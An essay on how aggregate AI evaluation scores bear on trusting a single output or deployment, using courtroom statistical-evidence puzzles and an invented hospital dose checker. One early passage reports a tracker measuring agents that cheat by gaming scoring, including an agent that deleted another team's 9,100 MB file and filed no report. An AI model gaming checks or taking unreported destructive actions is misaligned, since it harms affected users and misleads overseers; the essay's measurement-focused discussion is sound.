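# When aggregate evaluation results justify trusting an AI system in a particular case

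## What evaluation results measure and what a single decision requires

To evaluate an AI system, someone runs it on a set of cases, scores each response by a rule, and reports a number for the whole set. Developers publish these numbers with new models, and buyers and regulators consult them. The number describes performance over many cases, often thousands, but the decision it has to inform may concern only one, such as a dose for a patient, a filing in a lawsuit, or a month of unsupervised work by an AI system. Whether the number can justify that decision is a question about evidence that mostly predates AI. Philosophers have long disputed how a frequency in a group bears on a single member, and lawyers have disputed whether a court may decide against someone on such a frequency alone.

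### Test items, scoring rules and rates

To build an evaluation, a developer first collects test items, such as questions, images, documents, or whole tasks for an agent (a system that works through many steps with software tools). A scoring rule marks each response, most often as a pass or a fail, and the evaluator averages the marks into an accuracy or a failure rate. An aggregate result is a number like this that summarises a system's performance over many test cases.

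*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. In one example, a user who means no harm asks for the right dose of a drug, and a bad answer could still cause harm. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than the one before it, it means that the model did better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

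Even a simple percentage needs careful interpretation, as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows. The security company launched the tracker in December 2026 as a public record of how leading models behave on its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks by taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%.

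Gray Swan defines the 0.8% figure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A scenario is a set task in a set situation, and a run is one attempt at it. Each scenario counts equally in the average. Faisal describes the figure as a share of scenarios, which cannot be right, since one scenario in 25 is already 4%. Nor is it the share of customers' tasks on which the model cheats, or the chance that it will cheat on the next one. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8% of its runs on every scenario. A customer whose task resembled the one bad scenario would want to know which of these models they were getting, but the average is the same for both.

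The figure also comes from a limited number of runs, five for each variant of a scenario. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Its underlying rate could plausibly be less than a third of the published one or nearly twice as high.

Most safety tests produce numbers of this kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. Some benchmark makers present these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, typically without a margin of error. The paper recommends "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" instead. The wording matters because a probability for the next run has to be inferred from past runs, and that inference can be wrong even when the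 observed frequency is accurate.

Their review also found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and that only 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades. A plain failure rate counts a trivial slip and a tenfold overdose as one error each. Evaluators can address this by setting a separate target for severity. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a page of advice for software developers, includes a sample target that requires 99.5% of outputs on 10,000 test posts to be non-toxic and 90% of errors to cause nothing worse than inconvenience. This is more informative than a single rate, but it would still allow up to 50 toxic outputs, and up to a tenth of the errors could be grave.

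### A hospital with two decisions

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A hospital has acquired an AI system that checks drug doses. A doctor enters an order, and the system answers whether the dose is right for the patient. Before putting it to use, the hospital tried the system on 10,000 test orders for which it already knew the correct answers. The system got 20 of them wrong, and the errors fell very unevenly:

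| Test orders | Number | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Adults | 9,800 | 8 | about 0.08% |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

None of the errors was fatal.

A doctor at the hospital must decide whether to accept one answer from the system or have someone check it. The hospital's managers must decide whether to let the system run unsupervised on 100,000 orders a year.

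The doctor needs to know whether an output claim is true, an output claim being the claim that one particular answer or action of a system is correct. The managers need a deployment claim, which says that the system will not fail seriously during one particular period of use. It is tempting to think that a good test record supports both or neither. It doesn't, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take the 0.2% at face value as the chance of an error on any order, and suppose that errors strike independently of one another. Tonight's answer is then correct with a probability of 99.8%. For *n* orders, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

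1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

which is about 18% for 100 orders and 86% for 1,000. At 100,000 orders a year the hospital handles some 274 a day, so the first error will more likely than not arrive within about thirty hours. Over the full year at least one error is as good as certain, and the managers should expect around 200. If any wrong dose counts as a serious failure, the very record that makes the output claim highly probable makes the deployment claim almost certainly false.

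The two can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the hospital has a second system that transcribes staff meetings and makes errors in most transcripts, so nobody should expect the next one to be flawless. But a year of transcripts could easily pass without serious harm to anyone, because a garbled name in meeting minutes is rarely serious.

So a deployment claim has no definite meaning until someone defines "serious". If the managers mean a patient's death, their test contains no failures, and how much that should reassure them is a separate statistical problem. They also have to look beyond the system's answers. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effects on the world around it, such as the behaviour and decisions of its users or the other systems connected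 to it. The hospital's test of 10,000 orders is of the first type and measures how often the system gives wrong answers. How often a wrong answer would reach a patient depends on nurses, pharmacists and pumps, which the test did not include.

### From most cases to this one

Suppose the doctor reasons as follows. The system answers 99.8% of dose orders correctly; this is a dose order; so the system has answered this one correctly. The argument has a standard form:

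- Most F are G.
- This is an F.
- Therefore, this is a G.

Philosophers call this inference the statistical syllogism, or direct inference. The group F is the reference class, the group of cases whose frequency serves as the probability for the new case. People have long relied on such inferences for much of their reasoning. Aristotle allowed arguments from what happens for the most part, and insurers have set premiums by rough frequencies since the fourteenth century. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it cured most of the patients in a trial reasons this way, as does a passenger who boards an aircraft calmly because nearly all flights land safely. Henry Kyburg, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, thought that every probability statement ultimately rests on an inference of this form.

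The argument is not deductive, however, because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. The hospital has twenty counterexamples in its own files. Each is a test order that the system got wrong, even though it answered 99.8% of the test orders correctly. If we apply the argument to each of the 10,000 test orders, we get 10,000 strongly supported conclusions. Together they imply that the system made no errors, which contradicts the premise that it answered 99.8% correctly.

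A further difference, which matters more in practice, is that adding premises can weaken a statistical syllogism but cannot make a valid deductive argument invalid. If all F are G, and this is an F, then learning more about this F gives no reason to withdraw the conclusion. But if the doctor's patient turns out to be a child, the premise about all orders remains true, while an equally true rival premise puts the chance of a correct answer at 94%. Which rate the doctor should use is itself a hard question. A statistical syllogism is only as good as the reasoner's reasons for thinking that nothing else about the case makes a difference.

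The doctor's first premise also depends on an inference. The hospital knows how the system did on 10,000 test orders, and tonight's order was not one of them. To apply that record, the doctor has to reason from the tested orders to orders in general, and then from orders in general to this one. If the test orders came mostly from day clinics and tonight's comes from intensive care, the first step may fail even if the second is sound. Statisticians worry mostly about the step from sample to population, while the step from population to individual has troubled lawyers, who have invented a series of imaginary trials to show what seems wrong with it.

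### Grounds for relying on an answer

One possible justification for the doctor to act on the answer without being certain of it is probabilistic assurance, which means that the system's estimated probability of failure is low enough to justify relying on it. How low it must be depends on the stakes. An error rate of 0.2% might be acceptable for vitamin supplements but not for chemotherapy. On this approach, the doctor needs to know only which group tonight's answer belongs to and the error rate for that group.

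The doctor could also ask a pharmacist to calculate the dose independently from the patient's weight and the drug's reference range. If the results agree, the doctor has a case-specific guarantee, meaning grounds for relying on the system that come from examining this output or this deployment, and not only from the system's past success rate. The managers could seek something similar for the whole year, for instance by installing a simple program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. The word "guarantee" here refers to where the grounds come from, not how strong they are. Pharmacists miscalculate and blocking programs have bugs, so a guarantee in this sense may leave a higher chance of error than a good statistical record would.

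Both are grounds for reliance, which many philosophers would hesitate to call trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, as people do with ladders and train timetables. Trust in the richer sense is an attitude towards someone who can treat other people's dependence on them as a reason to act well, which is why a friend, unlike a ladder, can betray a person. It is disputed whether an AI system could ever be a proper object of this attitude, and some hold that calling any AI trustworthy is a category mistake. The hospital does not need to settle this dispute, because its doctor and managers are asking about reliance: whether they may act on what the system produces.

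Some authors use "trust" for something much closer to reliance, and their most useful distinction is between the system and its output. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero imagine an image classifier that has passed its tests for recognising wolves. It labels pictures of a wolf and a Siberian husky "wolf". Two people who know about the tests see the labels. One of them, a dog trainer, rejects the label on the husky, while the other accepts it. In the first of the paper's two senses of trust, both people trust the classifier because they have evidence that it behaves as expected, and a single error does not change that. The second sense also requires the output to be compatible with what the person already believes. In this sense, the trainer trusts the classifier on the wolf but not on the husky.

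The trainer is plainly right to refuse, though the test record gave no reason to. The second person's case is more troubling, because on these definitions that person trusts the classifier in both senses and is still wrong about the husky. The label fits the second person's beliefs only because that person knows too little about dogs for it to conflict with any of them. Checking an answer against one's beliefs is of little use unless those beliefs would have exposed a mistake. If a doctor who has never prescribed for a child looks over the system's answer for one and sees nothing wrong, the doctor has hardly checked it.

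## Bare statistical evidence and the cases that made it a puzzle

Lawyers usually discuss the step from a group to one of its members through an imagined case in which a bus injures someone and it is unclear whose bus it was. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of the lawsuit. In one, an eyewitness who is right roughly 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but everyone agrees that the company owns roughly 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of a mistaken finding is about 30% in both versions, yet courts readily base a finding on the eyewitness and typically won't base one on the market share. In most jurisdictions, it is unclear whether a court would even admit the market share as evidence.

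The market share is bare statistical evidence, evidence that makes a claim about an individual probable only because the claim is true of most members of some group. The witness's report is individualized evidence, which is tied to the particular case in a way that bare statistical evidence is not. This definition leaves the tie unspecified because people disagree about what it is. Statistical evidence becomes a problem when it is bare, meaning that the statistic has to identify the culprit by itself. A court could properly use the market share to back up an eyewitness, as Adams (2023) points out in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*.

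### Gatecrasher, Prison Yard and the lottery ticket

Ross sets out the best-known variations in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. In Gatecrasher, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats but find that only 300 paid. They issued no tickets, so nobody can produce a stub. They sue John, who appears in a photograph of the event, and the probability that he did not pay is 70%. The same argument would work against everyone else in the stands, including those who paid.

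Prison Yard is the criminal counterpart. A hundred prisoners are exercising when 99 of them attack a guard. No evidence shows which prisoner took no part. The probability of guilt is 99% for whichever prisoner the prosecutor charges, but many people would still hesitate to convict.

The puzzle also arises outside court, as in a lottery case from *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986). Alfred believes, correctly, that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. He concludes that Bert will lose, which is 95% probable, and Bert does lose. Even so, Alfred did not know that Bert would lose, and selling more tickets to other people would not change this, however probable that made Bert's loss. Enoch and colleagues compare two ticket holders. One has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and has heard nothing about the draw. The other had better odds, but has looked up the winning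 numbers in a newspaper and not found their own. Allowing for misprints, the chance that the second ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would agree that the newspaper reader knows their ticket lost and that the other person doesn't.

One natural explanation of the courtroom cases is moral. Adams argues that a court that relies on a bare statistic wrongs the defendant by failing to guard against harming them unjustly. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the odds against a lottery ticket also seem to lack something that a newspaper report of the result provides, and no one is wronged in that case. The puzzle may therefore also bear on a doctor checking a dose, who accuses nobody. Whether courts should care about what the odds lack is a separate dispute. *Law, Philosophy and the Susceptible Skins of Living Beings* argues that no discovery about the nature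 of knowledge should change a judge's mind about Blue Bus.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

In a civil suit, the claimant has to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, which most people read as a probability above 50%. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. That standard has no official number, but Thomson reports a survey in which over two thirds of the judges translated it as 95% or less. By these measures the evidence in Blue Bus, Gatecrasher and Prison Yard is good enough. The result is an inconsistent set:

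- A court may find against someone whenever the evidence makes the claim against them probable enough.
- In these cases, the statistics alone make the claim probable enough.
- In these cases, a court may not find against the defendant on the statistics alone.

Each claim is plausible, but any two of them rule out the third. Ross calls the idea behind the first claim legal probabilism. Many philosophers who write on the puzzle reject it, so they have to explain what proof requires besides a high probability. Proposals include a causal connection between the evidence and the fact, a verdict that would have been different had the facts been different, and evidence that, if misleading, would call for an explanation.

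Others give up the third claim. *Statistical Evidence (2022)*, a law review article, argues that statistics alone should be enough, even for a criminal conviction. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, finds it implausible that they always are, since some statistics, such as those about race, raise moral objections of their own. Ross leaves open whether bare statistics are sometimes acceptable or never. DNA evidence makes it hard to defend the view that they never are. When the police find a suspect by searching a database, the only link to the crime may be a DNA match that a forensic scientist can describe only in terms of probability. Adams notes that such prosecutions are increasingly common and generally accepted, so anyone who rejects all bare statistics must either condemn these convictions or explain what is special about DNA.

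The second claim has critics too. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof (2015)* objects that the usual story omits how many blue buses belong to other owners and how many buses there are in town, so nobody can calculate the strength of the evidence. This is a fair criticism of how the story is told, but the missing details are easy to supply. In Thomson's version, six out of ten cabs in town on the night of an accident belonged to Red Cab. A reader who suspects that the cabs were unevenly spread can add to the story that the company admits they were not. Even with these details, finding against Red Cab still feels wrong.

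### Two real cases

Blue Bus is based on the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit held the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute run that included Main Street. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide, and the higher court upheld it because a private or chartered bus could have been using the street. The court said that the "mathematical chances" at most somewhat favoured Smith, which was not enough because proof required the tribunal to actually believe the claim on the evidence.

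The court in the real case heard no market-share figures. Scholars added the percentages later because they wanted a tidier example, and Thomson points out that the original evidence was "entirely nonstatistical". Evidence can therefore be bare, in the sense that matters here, without containing a number. Nor is statistical evidence always bare. Thomson imagines a job applicant who alleges racial discrimination and shows that the employer's workforce differs widely in racial composition from the local population. These statistics are evidence of an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer rejected this applicant.

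The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) often appears beside *Smith*, but it mostly concerns bad arithmetic. In 1964 someone pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a blonde woman running away, and one saw her get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description. At their trial the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, under which the probability that several independent events occur together is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then suggested these probabilities: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a woman with blonde hair, and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car.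 Their product is 1 in 12 million.

There was no evidence for any of the six figures, and the characteristics were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches. Even if the calculation had been sound, the prosecutor would have been wrong to treat the 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple fits the description as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. The court's appendix shows how much the two can differ. If 12 million couples could have been in the area, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting, there is about a 37% chance that no couple fits, about a 37% chance that exactly one does, and about a 26% chance that two or more do. The witnesses saw one such couple, which rules out the first possibility. The chance that there was at least one other is therefore 26 out of the remaining 63, or just over 40%.

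*Collins* therefore does not produce the puzzle, because the statistics did not make guilt highly probable and there was other evidence besides them. A neighbour identified Malcolm Collins as the driver, though uncertainly, and Janet's employer testified that Malcolm had collected her in a light yellow car at about the time of the robbery. The court quashed the conviction. It said it saw no inherent conflict between law and mathematics, but it doubted that any equation could show which of the matching couples was guilty. To test whether high probability is enough, we need a case where the probability is high.

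### What mock jurors did

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether people outside the law share the discomfort. Mock jurors read about a woman who saw a bus kill her dog but could not identify the bus. Some learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road and the Grey Bus Company for 20%. Others learned that an attendant whose records were wrong 20% of the time had logged a Blue Bus on the road when the accident happened. Both groups put the probability that Blue Bus was responsible at 80% on average, but only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, against 67.1% of the second. The difference therefore did not come from misunderstanding the statistics.

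In a second pair of cases, an official compared tyre tracks with the two companies' buses. In one, the official testified that the tracks matched 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of Grey Bus's. In the other, the official had used a technique that was right 80% of the time and believed that a Blue Bus was responsible. Jurors again put the probability at about 80% in each case, but tended to find the company liable only in the second. They tended not to in the first even though the tracks, unlike a market share, came from the accident itself. Wells suggested that jurors look for evidence that the facts could prove right or wrong. If a Grey Bus turned out to have killed the dog, the official's belief would be mistaken, but the match rates would still be correct.

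Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, reproduced the effect but favoured a different explanation, that jurors are reluctant to blame one company when they can easily imagine the other company's bus at the scene. In one case, the official conceded under cross-examination that a Grey Bus could have been responsible. Jurors who found this easier to imagine were less willing to blame Blue Bus, although they reported the same probability. Five experiments published in 2012 also reproduced the effect. In one, adding a witness shown under cross-examination to be unreliable changed the verdicts but not the estimated probability.

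That last result is a reason for caution about treating jurors' reactions as a guide to good evidence, since worthless testimony affected them too. The tyre-track result may also matter in practice for AI. If people react to software as they did to the official, they will accept "this dose is wrong" more readily than "80% of orders like this are wrong", even when the two outputs are equally likely to be right.

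### Statistics as evidence and statistics as credentials

Both versions of Blue Bus use the figure of 70%. In one, it is the company's market share and the only evidence against the company. In the other, it is the witness's success rate, which gives the court a reason to believe a separate piece of evidence, the witness's report about this particular bus. Without the success rate, the court would still have that report but would not know how far to believe it. A statistic can thus be the evidence about a case, or it can show how reliable a source of that evidence is.

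*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) shows that the same description can serve as either kind of evidence. In one version of its example, an eyewitness saw a young man at the scene of a crime, and the defendant is a young man. In the other, there is no eyewitness, but young people commit this type of crime more often than older people, and the defendant is a young man. The difference is that somebody observed something at the scene in the first version, not that the description is more exact, since "young man" fits thousands of people either way.

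The probability that a witness's report is true depends on how common the reported thing is, as well as on the witness's accuracy. Enoch and colleagues assume that of every 100 buses the witness identifies as Blue Bus's, about 30 belong to someone else. This is different from assuming that the witness is right about 70% of all buses. Suppose a witness names a cab's colour correctly 80% of the time, in a town where 10 cabs in 100 are blue and the rest are green. The witness will call 8 of the 10 blue cabs blue, but also 18 of the 90 green ones, so a report of "blue" is true in only 8 cases out of 26, or 31%. Some participants in *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty*, a study that used a version of this problem, lowered their confidence in the witness because blue cabs were rare. Similarly, an AI system that looks for rare errors can have excellent overall accuracy even though most of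 its alarms are false.

An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether an AI system's output is evidence about the particular case, as a witness's testimony would be. The hospital's dose checker got 20 of its 10,000 test orders wrong. If exactly 20 of those orders contained a wrong dose, a program that approved every order without reading it would also have scored 99.8%. When such a program approves tonight's order, the doctor learns only that most orders are right, just as the court in Blue Bus learns only that the Blue Bus company runs most of the buses.

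Few real predictors are this crude, but some come close. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of infection from age and ward alone gives the same estimate for everyone of that age on that ward. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness (2024)*, which connects the courtroom debate with research on fair algorithms, relies on a distinction between predictive and diagnostic evidence. Age and ward are predictive evidence because they affect how likely a patient is to have an infection. A blood count is diagnostic evidence if the infection has altered it.

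A dose checker that compares the ordered dose with this patient's weight and this drug's limits resembles the eyewitness. Its answer is based on the order itself, and its test record is a reason to trust that answer. But a system that is given the patient's data may not use them, and then it does not resemble the eyewitness. The hospital could check by entering the same order with ten times the dose and seeing whether the answer changes.

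The managers who want to run the system unsupervised for a year cite the same 10,000 tests, but their position is different. They need a deployment claim, and nobody has examined the coming year and reported that it contains no serious failure. With no such report for the test record to support, the record is all the evidence they have. Like Alfred with Bert's tickets, they have odds but no news of the outcome, however carefully the system examines each order. They are worse off than Alfred in one way, because he could work out the odds exactly by counting tickets and they have to estimate theirs from a sample. A customer who cites Gray Swan's 0.8% cheating rate as proof that an agent will behave through a month of unsupervised work is in the same position as the managers.

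### The parity objection

A sceptic will reply that the witness is no better than the market share, because a court has only a statistic to justify its trust in the witness. Enoch and colleagues raise this objection to their own position. The bus belongs to a set of which 70% are Blue Bus's in one version, and to a set of which the witness identifies 70% correctly in the other. The sceptic asks why the second percentage should support a finding if the first cannot. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* extends the point to all evidence, on the grounds that all evidence is ultimately probabilistic. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro suggests that the only difference may be how visible the risk of error is. In a prison case with a 4% chance of error, anyone can see the risk from the evidence, whereas eyewitness testimony carries a risk that has not been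 quantified. Shaviro doubts that this could support a strong moral distinction, but grants that the intuition that the cases differ is stubborn.

The objection's premise, that all evidence relies on generalizations, is correct. Di Bello and colleagues accept it even though they defend case-specific evidence. In the hospital, too, the doctor's reason for believing the dose checker is its success rate on other people's orders.

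The program that approves everything does not answer the objection, even though it has the same accuracy as the real checker and would never catch a wrong dose. The real checker could have caught all 20 wrong doses in the test and made its 20 errors by rejecting good orders. Every order it approved would then have been right, compared with 99.8% of those the other program approved. A defender of parity can say that this difference in probability is why the real checker is better. A reply to the objection needs cases in which the probability is the same even after the answer is given, as in Enoch and colleagues' bus and lottery-ticket cases.

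In such a case, anyone who prefers the witness must name an advantage other than a higher probability. Enoch and colleagues observe that calling the testimony "about" this bus only renames the problem. Thomson concedes that eyewitnesses may be less reliable than some statistics, but holds that individualized evidence provides something valuable for a reason other than raising the probability. Thomson looks for it in what caused the witness to believe that the cab was red. Enoch and colleagues look for it in what the witness would have reported if the bus had belonged to someone else.

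## Causal connection, sensitivity and modal safety

A witness's report may add something because of what caused it, or because of what the witness would have said had the facts been different. A third proposal is that a verdict based on the report could not easily have been wrong. Each proposal also gives a doctor or hospital manager something to ask about an AI system besides its accuracy.

### Causes and guarantees

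Thomson suspects that people in these cases want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact at issue. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. The evidence might also be a cause of the accident. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, that would explain why one of its cabs was weaving across the road. Or the evidence and the accident might share a cause. If a red cab with a visibly drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness would explain both accidents.

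The market share has no such connection. The colour of the cab that caused the accident did not cause six out of ten cabs to be red, and that proportion does not explain why this cab was red. Likewise, in Blue Bus, the witness's report is individualized evidence, but the company's 70% share is not. On Thomson's account, testimony can also be individualized evidence for one claim and not for another. Mrs Smith, the injured driver in Thomson's story, saw a cab coming at her. Her report is individualized evidence that it was a cab, because its being a cab explains why it looked like one, but not that it was red, since a cab doesn't need to be red to look like a cab.

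Thomson returns to lotteries to explain why causes should matter to a court. Alfred expects Bert to lose only because of the odds, so he is merely lucky if he is right. Alice expects Bertha to lose a different lottery because the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub and the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs. If Alice is right about the stub, the fact she relies on will cause Bertha to lose, which in Thomson's terms means that it guarantees the loss. Such a guarantee is not a logical proof, and people can wrongly think they have such a guarantee. Thomson's guarantee is also more demanding than a case-specific guarantee, which a pharmacist's check provides even if the pharmacist makes a mistake.

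Since people can be wrong about having a guarantee, Thomson requires them to be only "more or less sure" of one, and surer when a mistake would do more harm. Someone who put cold chicken in the icebox this morning can tell a hungry friend, "I know there's chicken in the icebox." Burglars may have eaten it, but in that case the friend would only have wasted a short walk. If a mistake would be terrible for the friend, the speaker ought to get up and look. Thomson explains the two legal standards of proof in the same way. A civil jury must think it more probable than not that the facts before it guarantee the defendant's liability, and a criminal jury must be sure of a guarantee beyond reasonable doubt.

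This gives Thomson a reply to the parity objection. The witness's record with colours supports the belief that the cab's redness caused the report. That causal connection is the guarantee, and the record does not replace it.

The weak point in Thomson's account is the word "appropriate". A company with more cabs on the road has more chances to cause an accident, so the size of its fleet is causally relevant. Thomson could answer that the party would have made Red Cab's drivers more dangerous, whereas a large fleet leaves each cab as likely to crash as any other. That is plausible, but it assumes we already have a sense of which causes count, which the account was meant to explain. Enoch and colleagues object more generally that Thomson's discussion assumes a causal theory of knowledge that almost everyone now rejects. But Thomson does allow for guarantees without causes, as when one mathematical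 truth entails another.

For the hospital's dose checker, the causal question is whether the dose's being right helped to produce the answer "right". For the managers' deployment claim, the test record is individualized evidence that the system is competent, but not that it has no rare defects. The same software produced the good test results and will produce next year's answers, so the two have a common cause, like the two accidents with the drunk driver. This makes Thomson's account seem more encouraging than the comparison with Alfred. But the system's general competence would explain a good test record whether or not it also had a rare, deadly defect, just as, in the case of Mrs Smith's report, being a cab explains looking like a cab whatever the colour.

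### What the witness would have said otherwise

Enoch and colleagues replace the question about causes with one about what would have happened if things had been different. A person's belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Evidence is likewise sensitive if it would most probably not have been there had the claim been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have named the Blue Bus Company. But the company would still have owned 70% of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still have found against it. The same test distinguishes the ticket holder who has read the results in a newspaper from the one who knows only the odds.

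In a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and soon afterwards believes that it has reached the basement. Most people would say that this person knows it has. But the person would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, so the belief is insensitive. Pardo (2018), in *Safety vs. Sensitivity*, argues on such grounds that sensitivity has little effect on the value of legal evidence.

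In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre reply that they claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, not that all knowledge must be sensitive. A single exception doesn't refute this, just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the claim that smoking causes cancer. This is fair, but it makes sensitivity less useful for judging a new case, because the person judging it has to work out whether it is an exception.

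The sensitivity test has no definite result until someone decides which facts to hold fixed. In one of Pardo's cases, the law forbids possessing 500 grams or more of a drug, and a chemist testifies that the defendant had over a kilogram. The chemist's method overestimates by a gram at most. Pardo reasons that the nearest possibility in which the defendant is innocent is one with just under 500 grams, where the chemist would still have reported an illegal amount. If so, good testimony is insensitive. Enoch and Spectre answer that the possibility with the closest weight need not be the nearest one. The drug might come in 200-gram packets, or the defendant might not have bothered with less than a kilogram. In either case, the chemist would have correctly reported a legal amount.

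Rare crimes raise a similar difficulty. If the defendant had not committed the crime, perhaps nobody would have, and there would have been no trial. Even a conviction based on bare statistics would then count as sensitive. Enoch and Spectre avoid this by holding the crime and the trial fixed and asking what the court would have decided if this defendant had been innocent. They choose what to hold fixed based on why people distrust bare statistics, and that reason does not depend on how common the crime is.

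A doctor who applies the test to an output claim has to make the same kind of choice. Suppose the dose checker approves an order for 50 milligrams, and the doctor asks whether it would have approved the order if the dose had been wrong. If dosing errors at this hospital are mostly misplaced decimal points, the answer depends on how the checker handles 5 and 500 milligrams. If they are mostly doses copied from the previous patient, it depends on a different set of orders, many of them for ordinary amounts. Re-entering the order with ten times the dose would therefore test for misplaced decimal points but not for copied doses. The overall error rate does not settle the question, because a system can be excellent in general and still miss the mistake this doctor was most likely to make.

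### Evidence that misleads

Suppose a normally reliable witness testifies that a red taxi hit someone, but the taxi was green. The taxi's being red cannot have caused the testimony, because it wasn't red. The testimony isn't sensitive either, since the witness made the claim even though it was false. In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) discuss the philosopher Martin Smith's objection that on both accounts such testimony is not individualized evidence. Yet it is the same kind of evidence as an accurate report, and a court would treat it the same way. The accounts also don't help a court decide whether a defendant is liable, because it would need to know that already to tell whether the evidence is individualized. Schmidt and colleagues prefer an account based on normic support, where the test is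 whether an error would need explaining.

Enoch and colleagues reply that they are describing the good case, in which the claim is true and the evidence is sound. They accept that misleading testimony can be insensitive. Lawyers often discredit a witness by showing that the witness would have said the same thing anyway. But Enoch and colleagues argue that bare statistics are insensitive even in the good case. Even if a Blue Bus was at the scene, the market share would have been the same without it. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this reply and note that Thomson could make a similar one, but they are more convinced by an account that covers both good and bad cases from the start.

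The reply does at least answer the complaint that the accounts are useless in court. Before reaching a verdict, a court can find out whether the witness had a clear view and can tell red from green, and so whether testimony of this kind would normally have been different if the taxi had been green. The drawback is that the accounts now apply to kinds of evidence instead of single items, so someone has to decide whether to group this witness with witnesses in general or with witnesses on dark nights. A doctor using a dose checker is in a similar position to the court. A mistaken approval looks just like a correct one, but engineers can establish in advance which kinds of wrong dose the checker normally catches.

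### How easily a verdict could have been wrong

Pritchard (2018), in *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice*, imagines two hidden bombs. One will explode only if a certain set of numbers comes up in the next national lottery draw. The other will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of 14 million to one for both bombs, but holds that the lottery bomb is much riskier because it would go off if just a few coloured balls fell differently, whereas the other requires an incredible run of events.

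Philosophers express this difference in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world is close if it differs little from the actual world. A belief is modally safe if it is true in the close worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Sensitivity depends on the nearest world in which the claim is false, however remote it is, while modal safety depends only on close worlds. The belief about the rubbish bag is therefore modally safe as long as the bag could not easily have snagged.

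In Pritchard's version of Blue Bus, the company is 90% likely to be responsible. A bus from another company could still easily have been there that day, so a verdict based on the statistic could easily have been wrong. If a reliable eyewitness saw a blue bus, Pritchard thinks a mistaken verdict would require something like a conspiracy in which the rival company paints one of its buses blue. This is more convincing for an excellent witness than for the usual one, who is wrong about 30% of the time. Enoch and Spectre point out that such a witness is mistaken in some close worlds, so a verdict based on the testimony is not modally safe either.

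Sensitivity would face a similar problem without the words "most probably" in its definition. A defender of modal safety could also loosen the definition to tolerate errors in a few close worlds. But a lottery ticket wins in only a few close worlds. The belief that it has lost would then be modally safe, and the account would no longer explain why people who know only the odds don't know that their ticket has lost.

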